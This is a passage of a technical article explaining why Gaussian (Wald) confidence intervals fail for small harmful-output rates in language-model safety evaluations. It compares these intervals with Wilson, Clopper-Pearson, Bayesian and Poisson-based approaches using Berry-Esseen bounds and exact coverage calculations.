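# How many test items make Gaussian confidence intervals on small harmful-output rates trustworthy

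## Harmful-output rates, confidence intervals and coverage

Safety evaluators typically send a language model a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, have a person or another model label each output harmful or harmless, and report the share that are harmful. This share is an estimate, and a second batch of similar prompts would give a slightly different one. Careful evaluators therefore add a confidence interval, a range around the estimate calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in a stated percentage of repeated tests, usually 95%. The most common method treats the estimate's error as if it followed a normal, or Gaussian, distribution (the bell curve). This works fairly well with a few hundred prompts and a rate near one half, but it can be very inaccurate at rates of one in a thousand or less, which safety evaluators often care about.

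Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of requests that break the company's usage policy, which implies a harmful-output rate of about 1.24%. Published benchmarks rarely include such margins. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences by 29 experts, found that 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites this figure slightly more broadly, as the share of papers with any statistics. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figure describes the field as a whole, not safety testing in particular.

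The habit may be changing. Arawjo notes that proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and from NIST, the US standards agency, now call for confidence intervals. This helps only if the intervals are reliable, and an evaluator who uses the textbook formula will usually get a Gaussian interval.

### Why small rates matter

A harmful-output rate that looks negligible in a test can still produce harm every day in deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average. The footnote also treats this average as the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day, but that chance is about 63%, since some days bring none and others bring several. At a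 billion queries a day, the same rate produces about a thousand harmful outputs a day.

Few test sets are large enough to measure a rate near one in a million by counting, but one in a thousand is already a working target. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reserves the top grade of its AILuminate safety benchmark for systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. It keeps 12,000 private prompts for the official test. A system exactly at the 0.1% limit would give 12 violating responses on average over all those prompts, or one per hazard category if the prompts were spread evenly over the benchmark's twelve categories. When the rate is this small, the expected number of violating responses is a better guide to how much the test can reveal than the number of prompts.

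### The test set as a sample

A "true" rate has to be defined over a particular set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The evaluator uses the score on those questions to estimate the mean score over the whole population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for variation in which questions are included in the test.

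The harmful-output rate $p$ is the probability that an item from the population under test has a harmful output. A test item here means one prompt with one scored output.

Test items are often not drawn at random. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and only 7.0% used it for all of them. In 12.3% of cases, the authors used whatever datasets were at hand. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation from random sampling. If a test set consists of hand-written requests for dangerous help, even a perfect interval describes only the rate on requests of that sort, which may be far from the rate in everyday use.

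### From single outputs to a count

Each item scores 1 if its output is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. This score is a Bernoulli variable. Its mean is the harmful-output rate $p$, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is $p(1-p)$. The rate alone therefore determines how much the scores vary, which is not true of most quantities.

One prompt may produce a harmful output half the time and another almost never. This variation is not a problem if the evaluator draws prompts independently and scores one output for each, because the chance that a randomly drawn item is harmful is then $p$, the average over the whole population. Scoring several outputs from the same prompt would break the independence.

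With $n$ independent items, the number of harmful outputs $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The average of $X$ is $np$, the expected harmful count.

If an evaluator runs 600 independent prompts, a respectable size for a safety test, on a model whose true harmful-output rate is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of harmful outputs is $600 \times 0.001 = 0.6$. By the binomial formula, the test has a 54.9% chance of finding no harmful outputs, 33.0% of finding one, 9.9% of finding two and 2.3% of finding three or more. The evaluator divides the count by 600, so the estimate can be 0%, 0.17%, 0.33% or a larger multiple of 1/600, but never the true rate of 0.1%.

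### The standard error and the central limit theorem

Write $\hat p = X/n$ for the observed rate. Over repeated tests it varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and this is its standard error. In the example it is 0.129 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Dividing the standard error by $p$ gives the relative error, $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, and for small $p$ this is very nearly $1/\sqrt{np}$. The expected harmful count therefore sets the relative precision almost alone. A test with 0.6 expected harmful outputs has a typical error of about 130% of the true rate, whether that means 600 items at 1 in 1,000 or 600,000 items at 1 in a million.

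The standard error gives only the size of the error, so evaluators rely on the central limit theorem for the shape of its distribution. The theorem states that if we take the average of $n$ independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, subtract the mean and divide by the standard error, the distribution of the result approaches the standard normal as $n$ grows. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so for large $n$ the observed rate should fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ about 95% of the time.

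The theorem describes a limit and does not specify how large $n$ must be. (The separate Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the error at any given $n$.) In the 600-prompt example, the approximation is poor. A normal curve centred on 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.129% places about 22% of its probability below zero, where no observed rate can fall, while the real distribution has more than half of its probability at exactly zero.

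### Two intervals from one approximation

Suppose for now that the approximation is good enough. Then, with probability close to 95%,

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An evaluator knows $\hat p$ and wants to know $p$, but the standard error also depends on $p$. There are two common ways around this.

The simpler is to put $\hat p$ in place of $p$ under the square root. This gives the Wald interval,

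$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Miller gives this formula for yes/no scores, and most readers very likely met it in their first statistics course. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace it back to Laplace in 1812. Using $\hat p$ in place of $p$ is justified because $\hat p$ gets close to $p$ in large samples, so the estimated standard error gets close to the true one. This is a second large-sample argument in addition to the central limit theorem, and it is the weaker of the two when counts are small.

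The other way is to leave $p$ where it is and solve the inequality. Every candidate rate gets its own standard error, and the interval keeps those candidates for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. Squaring both sides and writing $z$ for 1.96 turns the condition into a quadratic inequality in $p$,

$$\left(1+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p^2-\left(2\hat p+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p+\hat p^2\le 0,$$

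and its two roots are the limits of the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Agresti and Coull credit the idea to Edwin B. Wilson in 1927. The interval's midpoint is $(X+1.92)/(n+3.84)$, which is roughly the harmful-output rate after adding two harmful and two harmless outputs to the data.

Both intervals are Gaussian and use the same 1.96. They differ only in the variance used for the standard error, which the Wald interval computes at the observed rate and the Wilson interval computes at each candidate rate. This hardly matters at ordinary rates and sample sizes, but it matters a great deal when counts are small. If the 600-prompt test finds one harmful output, the observed rate is 0.17%. The Wald interval then runs from −0.16% to 0.49%, although a rate can't be negative, and the Wilson interval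 runs from 0.03% to 0.94%. If the test finds no harmful output, the Wald standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

The margins in the system card look like Wald margins. Anthropic gives 98.45% (± 0.46%) for the model's standard thinking mode and 99.06% (± 0.36%) for extended thinking. If these are 95% margins on independent responses, solving the Wald formula for $n$ gives about 2,800 responses in each mode. The combined margin of 0.29% implies about 5,600, which matches the total for the two modes. At a harmful-output rate of 1.24%, 5,600 responses contain around 70 harmful ones, so a normal approximation is far more reliable there than in a test with only 0.6 expected harmful responses.

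### Coverage, and the question of sample size

A confidence interval's quality depends on its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate $p$. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Coverage is a property of the method used to compute the interval, so any single interval either contains $p$ or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which.

For a yes/no rate, nobody needs to estimate coverage by simulation, because only $n+1$ counts are possible. Agresti and Coull write it as a finite sum,

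$$C(p,n)=\sum_{k=0}^{n} I(k,p)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

where $I(k,p)$ is 1 if the interval computed from $k$ harmful outputs contains $p$, and 0 otherwise. In words: work out the interval for every possible count, keep the counts whose interval contains the true rate, and add up their probabilities.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the coverage of the 95% Wald interval tends to 95% as $n$ grows for any fixed rate, but tends to zero as the rate approaches zero for any fixed $n$. No test set is therefore large enough to make the interval reliable at every rate, so advice about "large samples" can mislead.

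Evaluators have disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Miller considers the central limit theorem applicable to any evaluation with many questions and finite-variance scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They give no hard threshold because, they argue, whether $n$ is large enough depends heavily on context. That is fair in general, but for a single rate from independent items, most of the context is $p$, and once $p$ is fixed, the sum above determines whether $n$ is large enough. Their simulations for single models also don't support applying "a few hundred" to rare harms, because they drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one draw in a thousand fell below 0.001.

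For a given harmful-output rate $p$, how large must $n$ be for a stated 95% interval to have close to 95% coverage? The evaluator has to choose a tolerance for "close". Coverage should also stay within that tolerance for every larger $n$, because it does not rise steadily with $n$, and a slightly larger test may have worse coverage.

Brown and colleagues reviewed eleven popular textbooks and found several rules for when the Wald interval is safe, including that $np$ and $n(1-p)$ must both be at least 5, or in some books at least 10. They object that nobody can check such a rule, because $p$ is unknown. An evaluator planning a test can instead set $p$ to the rate that matters for the decision, such as the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's top grade. The rule then requires at least 5,000 or 10,000 items, compared with the 600 in the example.

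## What the Berry-Esseen bound guarantees for one rate from 600 prompts

The Berry-Esseen theorem, which Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved independently in 1941 and 1942, limits the error of the normal approximation at every sample size. A rule such as "$np$ must be at least 5" doesn't show how large the error is when the rule holds, or how much larger it gets when the rule fails. The central limit theorem doesn't either, and *Teachable normal approximations to binomial and related probabilities or confidence bounds* (Mattner, 2025) calls it "hardly interpretable in any practically meaningful way". For 600 prompts and a harmful-output rate of 1 in 1,000, however, the Berry-Esseen limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

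### The theorem and the square root of n

Take $n$ independent scores $Y$ from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and define the moment ratio

$$\rho=\frac{E|Y-\mu|^3}{s^3}.$$

The ratio is never below 1, and it is large when a few rare scores lie far from the mean. If it is finite, the theorem gives, for every $n$,

$$\sup_x\left|P\!\left(\frac{\bar Y-\mu}{s/\sqrt n}\le x\right)-\Phi(x)\right|\le \frac{C\rho}{\sqrt n}.$$

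Here $\bar Y$ is the average score, $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on neither the distribution nor $n$. The left-hand side is the largest error, over all thresholds, in the normal approximation to the probability of falling at or below a threshold. If it equals 0.1, the approximation is off by 10 percentage points at some threshold.

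The usual proof works with characteristic functions. For a harmful-or-harmless score with mean $p$, this is the function $f(t)=E\,e^{it(Y-p)}$, which encodes the whole distribution. It is convenient because the characteristic function of a sum of $n$ independent scores is just $f(t)^n$. A normal variable with the same variance has the function $g(t)=e^{-p(1-p)t^2/2}$. Since the means and variances match, the power series of $f$ and $g$ agree up to the $t^2$ term, and the first disagreement comes at $t^3$. Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, show that

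$$|f(t)-g(t)|\le\frac{|t|^3}{6}E|Y-p|^3+\frac{t^4}{8}p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Going from one score to the sum of $n$ scores multiplies this difference by at most $n$. But the theorem concerns the sum divided by its standard deviation, so the relevant values of $t$ are about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, and $|t|^3$ shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$. Multiplying by $n$ leaves $n^{-1/2}$, with a factor in front proportional to $\rho$. The $t^4$ term contributes a smaller error, of order $1/n$. Esseen's smoothing inequality then converts the bound on the difference between characteristic functions into a bound on the difference between probabilities, which adds another error of order $\rho/\sqrt n$.

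### The bound for a harmful-output rate

A harmful output has probability $p$ and lies $1-p$ above the mean. A harmless one has probability $1-p$ and lies $p$ below it. Therefore

$$E|Y-p|^3=p(1-p)^3+(1-p)p^3=p(1-p)\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right],$$

and dividing by the cube of the standard deviation, $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, gives

$$\rho=\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This ratio equals 1 at a rate of one half and rises to 9.9 at 1 in 100, 31.6 at 1 in 1,000 and about 1,000 at one in a million. Rare harms are therefore among the worst data for a normal approximation, even though each score is only 0 or 1.

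Schulz (2016), in *The optimal Berry-Esseen constant in the binomial case*, proved that $C$ can be 0.4097 for scores with two possible values. The bound is then

$$0.4097\,\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}},$$

which for small $p$ is about $0.41/\sqrt{np}$. The number of items matters only through the expected harmful count. With 600 items and a rate of one half, the bound is 0.017, so the normal approximation is never off by more than 1.7 percentage points. With 600 items and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 0.53. A test with 600,000 items and a rate of one in a million gets the same 0.53, and cutting the bound in half takes four times the expected harmful count in either case.

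The bound of 0.53 guarantees very little. Mattner cites a result that any distribution lies within 0.541 of the normal distribution with the same mean and variance, so a single prompt would have given nearly the same assurance as these 600.

### Which constant applies

Mathematicians have worked for some eighty years to lower the proven value of $C$. Schulz gives Esseen's first value as 7.49, which would put the bound for the 600-prompt test at 9.7. That bound is uninformative, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The online table *The Berry–Esseen constant* lists records from 0.82 in 1967 down to 0.4690, which Irina Shevtsova proved in 2013 for all distributions and all sample sizes.

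Nobody can get below 0.4097. Esseen showed in 1956 that $C$ must be at least

$$\frac{3+\sqrt{10}}{6\sqrt{2\pi}}=0.4097\ldots$$

and the example that forces this value is a two-point score, just like a harmful-or-harmless label, with a rate of $(4-\sqrt{10})/2$, or about 0.42. Vladimir Zolotarev conjectured in 1966 that 0.4097 is the right constant for every distribution.

The conjecture is settled for two-point scores. Zolotukhin and colleagues came within 0.06% of Esseen's value. They used a supercomputer to calculate the error for every $n$ up to 500,000 on a very fine grid of rates, and an analytical argument for larger $n$. Schulz proved the exact value for every $n$ and $p$ through elementary but very long calculations. Most of those calculations deal with rates between 1/6 and 1/2. Below 1/6, where safety evaluators usually work, Schulz's bound follows from Shevtsova's 2013 inequality.

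*The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, September 2026) extended the constant to all distributions with a finite third absolute moment, for large enough $n$. The threshold is $2\lceil\exp(10^{17})\rceil$, which has about 43 quadrillion digits. He and Cheng did not try to make this threshold small, and they leave open whether the constant holds at every $n$. They suggest that sharper Berry-Esseen bounds could lead to better-calibrated statistical procedures.

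The new theorem changes nothing for binary outcomes, because Schulz's result already covers them at every sample size with the same constant. He and Cheng use that result in their proof. No later theorem could lower the constant for all rates at once, since Esseen's worst case is itself binary. The new theorem extends the result to other kinds of score, such as a severity grade from 0 to 10, but only above a sample size that no evaluator will ever reach. For such scores, 0.4690 remains the constant to use at ordinary sample sizes.

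An evaluator who cares only about small rates can do better than 0.4097, because Esseen's worst case is near 0.42 and small rates are far from it. Mattner derives from Shevtsova's work a bound of

$$\frac{0.3190}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}},$$

which is sharper than Schulz's whenever $p$ is below about 0.127. It lowers the figure for the 600-prompt test from 0.53 to 0.41. Shevtsova's inequality applied directly, $0.3031(\rho+0.646)/\sqrt n$, gives 0.40. These are real improvements, but the bound still shrinks only with the square root of the expected harmful count, and at 0.6 expected harmful outputs it is still very large.

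### The actual error, and where it comes from

The binomial formula gives the actual error directly. In the 600-prompt test, the error is largest at zero harmful outputs, where the true probability is 0.549 and the normal curve gives 0.219, a difference of 0.33. The bound of 0.53 is about 60% higher than the actual error, but the approximation is still bad.

Esseen also found what the error tends to as $n$ grows. Hipp and Mattner (2005), in *On the normal approximation to symmetric binomial distributions*, give the result in one line:

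$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\sqrt n\,\Delta_n=\frac{1}{6\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{3h}{s}+\frac{|\kappa_3|}{s^3}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_n$ is the largest error, $h$ is the spacing between possible scores, and $\kappa_3=E(Y-\mu)^3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a harmful-or-harmless score, $h=1$ and $\kappa_3=p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Writing $\sigma=\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ for the standard deviation of the harmful count, the leading error is

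$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}+\frac{|1-2p|}{6\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

When the harmful-output rate $p$ is small, the largest error in the normal approximation for $n$ prompts is roughly $0.27/\sqrt{np}$. About three quarters of this ($0.199/\sqrt{np}$) comes from counts being whole numbers, and the rest ($0.066/\sqrt{np}$) from the skew of their distribution.

The whole-number part of the error arises because the normal probability rises smoothly with the threshold, while the true probability stays flat between whole numbers and jumps at each one. Near the mean, each jump is about $0.40/\sigma$ high. A smooth curve does best by passing through the middle of the jump, which still leaves an error of about $0.20/\sigma$, half the jump's height, just before and just after it.

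The skewness part comes from the long right tail of a rare count. The number of harmful outputs can't fall below zero but can occasionally be several times its average, so more than half of the probability tends to lie at or below the mean. A normal curve is symmetric, so it can't match this. The count's skewness is $(1-2p)/\sigma$, which is 1.29 in the example, compared with zero for a normal distribution.

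A "continuity correction" separates the two parts of the error. It compares the distributions at half-way points, so that the probability of no harmful outputs corresponds to the normal probability below 0.5 instead of below 0. This reduces the largest error in the 600-prompt test from 0.33 to 0.10. The remaining error is close to the skewness term, which is 0.086 here. If $p$ is exactly one half, there is no skewness, and Mattner shows that the corrected error for any range of counts is at most $0.068/n$, about 0.0001 for 600 items. Mattner adds that no equally simple result exists for other rates. For rare harms, the correction does not remove the skewness error.

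The table below gives both versions of the bound and the leading error at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Other small rates give nearly the same errors at the same expected count of harmful outputs, but reaching that count takes a different number of items.

| Expected harmful count ($np$) | Items at $p=0.001$ | Bound with constant 0.4097 | Bound with constant 0.3190 | Leading error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
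| 1 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0084 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.0041 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 |

The leading error is a good estimate of the actual error, but not a guaranteed upper limit. With one expected harmful output, the leading error is 0.27 and the actual error is 0.24. With ten, the two agree to within about 0.001. Schulz found that the actual error can slightly exceed the leading error at rates below about 0.058. In Schulz's numerical work on the limiting case of very small $p$, the largest excess was 0.019%, at an expected count of 6.42, so an evaluator can safely ignore it.

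A better proof could bring the bounds closer to the last column but not much below it. Mattner shows that the error for any whole-number count with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at least $1/(2\sqrt{1+12\sigma^2})$. This minimum is 0.17 in the 600-prompt test, and for large counts it also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{np}$. The slow improvement down the table therefore comes from counts being whole numbers, and a better proof would not remove it.

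### What the bound guarantees for Wilson coverage

An error in a probability curve matters to an evaluator only if it changes how often the interval contains the true rate. For the Wilson interval the link is direct, because whether it contains $p$ depends on the standard error at $p$ itself. In terms of the harmful count $X$, its coverage is

$$P(np-1.96\sigma\le X\le np+1.96\sigma).$$

The normal approximation gives a coverage probability of 95%. The true coverage is the difference between two cumulative probabilities, one for each end of the range, and the Berry-Esseen theorem limits the error in each. Coverage can therefore differ from 95% by at most twice the bound, or about $0.82/\sqrt{np}$ when $p$ is small.

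To guarantee coverage within 5 percentage points of 95%, an evaluator needs

$$np\ge\left(\frac{0.82}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 270,$$

which at a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 270,000 items. A guarantee within 1 point takes an expected harmful count of about 6,700, or 6.7 million items. Mattner's bound for ranges of counts, $0.6379/\sigma$, lowers these requirements to about 163 and 4,070, or 163,000 and 4.07 million items. Either way, they are far above the 5,000 or 10,000 items that the textbook rules would require at the same rate. At an expected harmful count of 10, which satisfies the stricter of those rules, Mattner's bound guarantees coverage only to within 20 points.

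The guarantee is not much tighter for large published tests. For a system at the limit for AILuminate's top grade, with 12 expected violating responses, the theorem guarantees Wilson coverage within about 18 percentage points of 95% if the prompts are independent draws. For the Claude Opus 4.1 margins, which appear to be based on roughly 5,600 responses, it guarantees coverage within about 8 points. These figures apply to a single rate, and intervals that must hold for many harm categories at once need separate bounds.

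For the 600-prompt test, twice Schulz's bound is 1.06, so the bound doesn't rule out any coverage from 0% to 100%.

The Berry-Esseen bound is only an upper limit on the error, so the Wilson interval's actual error in this test can be small even though the bound is high. The normal range here runs from −0.92 to 2.12 harmful outputs, so the interval contains the true rate whenever the test finds none, one or two. The binomial probabilities of those counts add up to 97.7%, which is 2.7 points above the intended 95%, whereas the theorem allowed a deviation of any size.

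The theorem gives a pessimistic bound for this interval for two reasons. First, it covers the worst possible threshold, which is usually near the mean. Schulz plots the error for 30 items at a rate of one third, and it peaks around the mean count of 10 and becomes very small more than about four counts away. The Wilson interval depends on thresholds 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, where the normal curve is only about a seventh as high as at its peak and the jumps between whole numbers are correspondingly smaller. Second, doubling the worst-case error to cover both ends ignores that the leading skewness errors there are equal, so they cancel when one cumulative probability is subtracted from the other.

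The Wald interval poses the opposite danger. Its standard error comes from the observed rate, so the range of counts for which it contains $p$ is not symmetric around $np$. In the 600-prompt test, that range is one to four. The Berry-Esseen theorem can still bound the error in the normal approximation to the probability of this range, but with the exact end points, 0.07 and 4.94, that approximation is about 75% instead of 95%. The actual coverage is 45%, mainly because a test that finds no harmful outputs produces an interval containing only zero.

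The two intervals use the same data and the same normal approximation, and the bound is 0.53 for both, yet one covers the true rate in 97.7% of tests and the other in 45%. An evaluator therefore cannot use the bound alone to decide which interval to trust. A small bound would be good evidence for the Wilson interval, but a large one is only a reason to calculate the coverage another way, which for a single rate can be done with the exact binomial sum.

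### The Poisson approximation

The normal distribution is not the only approximation to a binomial count. The Poisson distribution describes the number of rare, independent events and depends only on their expected number, which here is $np$:

$$P(X=k)\approx e^{-np}\frac{(np)^k}{k!}.$$

The Poisson distribution takes only whole-number values, so it avoids the error that comes from fitting a continuous curve to counts. It also has a long right tail when its mean is small, so it reproduces nearly all of the skewness. The next table compares it with the exact binomial probabilities for 600 prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The normal column uses the half-way points between whole numbers, which favours the normal approximation.

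| Harmful outputs | Binomial (exact) | Poisson | Normal, half-way points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 54.86% | 54.88% | 44.86% |
| 1 | 32.95% | 32.93% | 42.89% |
| 2 | 9.88% | 9.88% | 11.55% |
| 3 or more | 2.30% | 2.31% | 0.71% |

The normal approximation understates the chance of three or more harmful outputs by a factor of more than three. An evaluator who relied on it would be too quick to treat three harmful outputs as proof that the true rate exceeds 1 in 1,000.

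The Poisson approximation has its own error bound, and a much more useful one. Choi and Xia state the result, which Barbour and Hall proved in 1984. When every item has the same rate, it becomes

$$d_{TV}\le p\left(1-e^{-np}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of counts. The counts for which an interval contains $p$ form such a set, so the bound applies directly to coverage, without doubling, for both the Wald and Wilson intervals. For the 600-prompt test, the bound is 0.00045 and the actual distance is about 0.00023. Coverage calculated from the Poisson formula is therefore off by less than 0.05 percentage points, while the Berry-Esseen theorem guarantees nothing about coverage for this test.

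The Poisson approximation gets better as $p$ falls because its error comes from treating each item as if it could produce two or more harmful outputs, when a real item with one scored output can produce at most one. This error is at most $p^2$ for one item, so over $n$ items it is at most $np^2$, which is the expected harmful count multiplied by $p$. The Barbour-Hall result shows that the total error also never exceeds $p$, however many items there are. If the rate falls to one in a million and the test grows to 600,000 items, the expected harmful count is still 0.6 and the Berry-Esseen bound is still 0.53, but the Poisson bound drops to less than one in two million.

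At ordinary rates, the normal approximation has the smaller error bound instead. For 600 items and a rate of 30%, Schulz's bound for the normal approximation is 0.02, while the Poisson bound is 0.3. The normal approximation is accurate when $np$ is large and the Poisson approximation when $p$ is small, so both can be accurate in a very large test of a rare harm. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the leading normal error falls below the Poisson bound of 0.001 only when the expected harmful count reaches about 71,000, which requires about 71 million items.

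An evaluator with a computer can use the exact binomial probabilities and needs neither approximation. The Poisson formula is still useful for planning, because $n$ and $p$ enter it only through their product. A coverage calculation for a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 0.6 expected harmful outputs therefore gives almost the same result for any smaller rate with the same expected count.

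## How often each interval contains the true rate

In the 600-prompt test at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, coverage depends almost entirely on the results with zero to five harmful outputs, because six or more turn up in fewer than one test in 20,000. Listing the intervals for each of these six results shows why coverage is 45% for the Wald interval and 98% for the Wilson interval.

### Six possible results

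The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, makes a useful third comparison because it avoids the normal distribution altogether. If the test finds $x$ harmful outputs, its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X\ge x\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le x\mid p_U)=0.025,$$

with $p_L=0$ when $x=0$. In words, the lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would. Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives both limits as quantiles of Beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta$(x,\,n-x+1)$ and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta$(x+1,\,n-x)$, so most statistical software computes them in one line.

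This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. Its upper limit falls below the true rate only when the count of harmful outputs is unusually low, which has less than a 2.5% chance of happening. Its lower limit falls above the true rate only when the count is unusually high, which also has less than a 2.5% chance.

The table lists the three intervals for each result, in percent. The true rate is 0.1%.

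| Harmful outputs | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 54.9% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.636 | 0 to 0.613 |
| 1 | 33.0% | −0.160 to 0.493 | 0.029 to 0.938 | 0.004 to 0.925 |
| 2 | 9.9% | −0.128 to 0.795 | 0.091 to 1.207 | 0.040 to 1.199 |
| 3 | 2.0% | −0.064 to 1.064 | 0.170 to 1.460 | 0.103 to 1.454 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.016 to 1.318 | 0.260 to 1.701 | 0.182 to 1.698 |
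| 5 | 0.04% | 0.106 to 1.561 | 0.356 to 1.936 | 0.271 to 1.934 |

When the true rate is 0.1%, the Wald interval contains it only if the test produces one to four harmful outputs, which happens in 45.1% of tests. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, report 45.2% for nearly the same case, with 601 items. The textbook planning formula gives that sample size for a margin of 4 percentage points when the analyst assumes a rate of one half for lack of better information. With 601 items, Wald coverage is 5.8% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and 0.6% if it is 1 in 100,000.

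The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate of 0.1% for the same counts as the Wilson interval, zero to two, so its coverage is also 97.7%. Neither interval could have exactly 95% coverage here. Counts of zero and one have a combined probability of 87.8%, and adding two raises it to 97.7%, so no method that includes the counts in order from zero upward can have coverage between those figures.

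### Intervals from a Beta posterior

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the data to give a posterior distribution. With a Beta$(r,s)$ prior, the posterior is Beta$(x+r,\,n-x+s)$, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. Setting $r=s=1$ makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible before the test. The Jeffreys prior, $r=s=1/2$, puts more weight near 0 and 1.

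Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the prior. An evaluator can still check its coverage, which in the 600-prompt test depends on the choice of prior. The Jeffreys interval contains the true rate of 0.1% when the test finds zero, one or two harmful outputs, so its coverage is 97.7%. The uniform-prior interval has a lower limit of 0.103% when the test finds two, so it misses the true rate and its coverage is only 87.8%.

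The uniform prior has a worse problem at still smaller rates. When 600 prompts yield no harmful output, the lower limit of its interval is 0.004%. If the true rate is 0.001%, the interval never contains it, whatever the count. Extending the interval down to zero whenever the count is zero solves this.

### Why the Wald interval fails

The Wald interval has two faults at small rates. The first is that its width depends on the observed rate. Suppose a test has 10 expected harmful outputs. If it finds 5, the Wald interval, expressed in counts, runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 and excludes 10. If it finds 15, which is equally far from 10, the interval runs from 7.4 to 22.6 and includes 10. A test that finds too few harmful outputs therefore produces both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

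Most of the Wald interval's misses understate harm. Ideally, a 95% interval's upper limit falls below the true rate in 2.5% of tests, and its lower limit falls above it in another 2.5%. With 10 expected harmful outputs, the Wald upper limit is too low in 6.7% of tests and the lower limit is too high in 0.7%. With 100 expected, the figures are still about 3.7% and 1.8%. In the 600-prompt test, they are 54.9% and 0.04%. This imbalance is a problem for safety evaluators because they usually use the upper limit to decide whether a model looks safe enough.

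The Wald interval's narrow width near 0 can also be mistaken for precision. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared average lengths and found that several alternatives are shorter than the Wald interval except when the rate is near 0 or 1. Near 0, the Wald interval is short because it leaves out rates it should include.

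The second fault is the zero-width interval after a count of zero. Because of it, Wald coverage can never exceed the chance of finding at least one harmful output,

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

This cap on coverage reaches 95% only when $np$ is about 3, or 2,995 items at a rate of 1 in 1,000. With fewer items, coverage stays below 95% even if the interval contains the true rate at every nonzero count of harmful outputs. In the 600-prompt test, the cap is 45.1%, and the interval's coverage is only 0.04 percentage points lower.

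A version of the Berry-Esseen theorem addresses the Wald interval more directly. The usual theorem concerns an average divided by its true standard error. The Wald interval contains $p$ when the ratio

$$T=\frac{\hat p-p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}}$$

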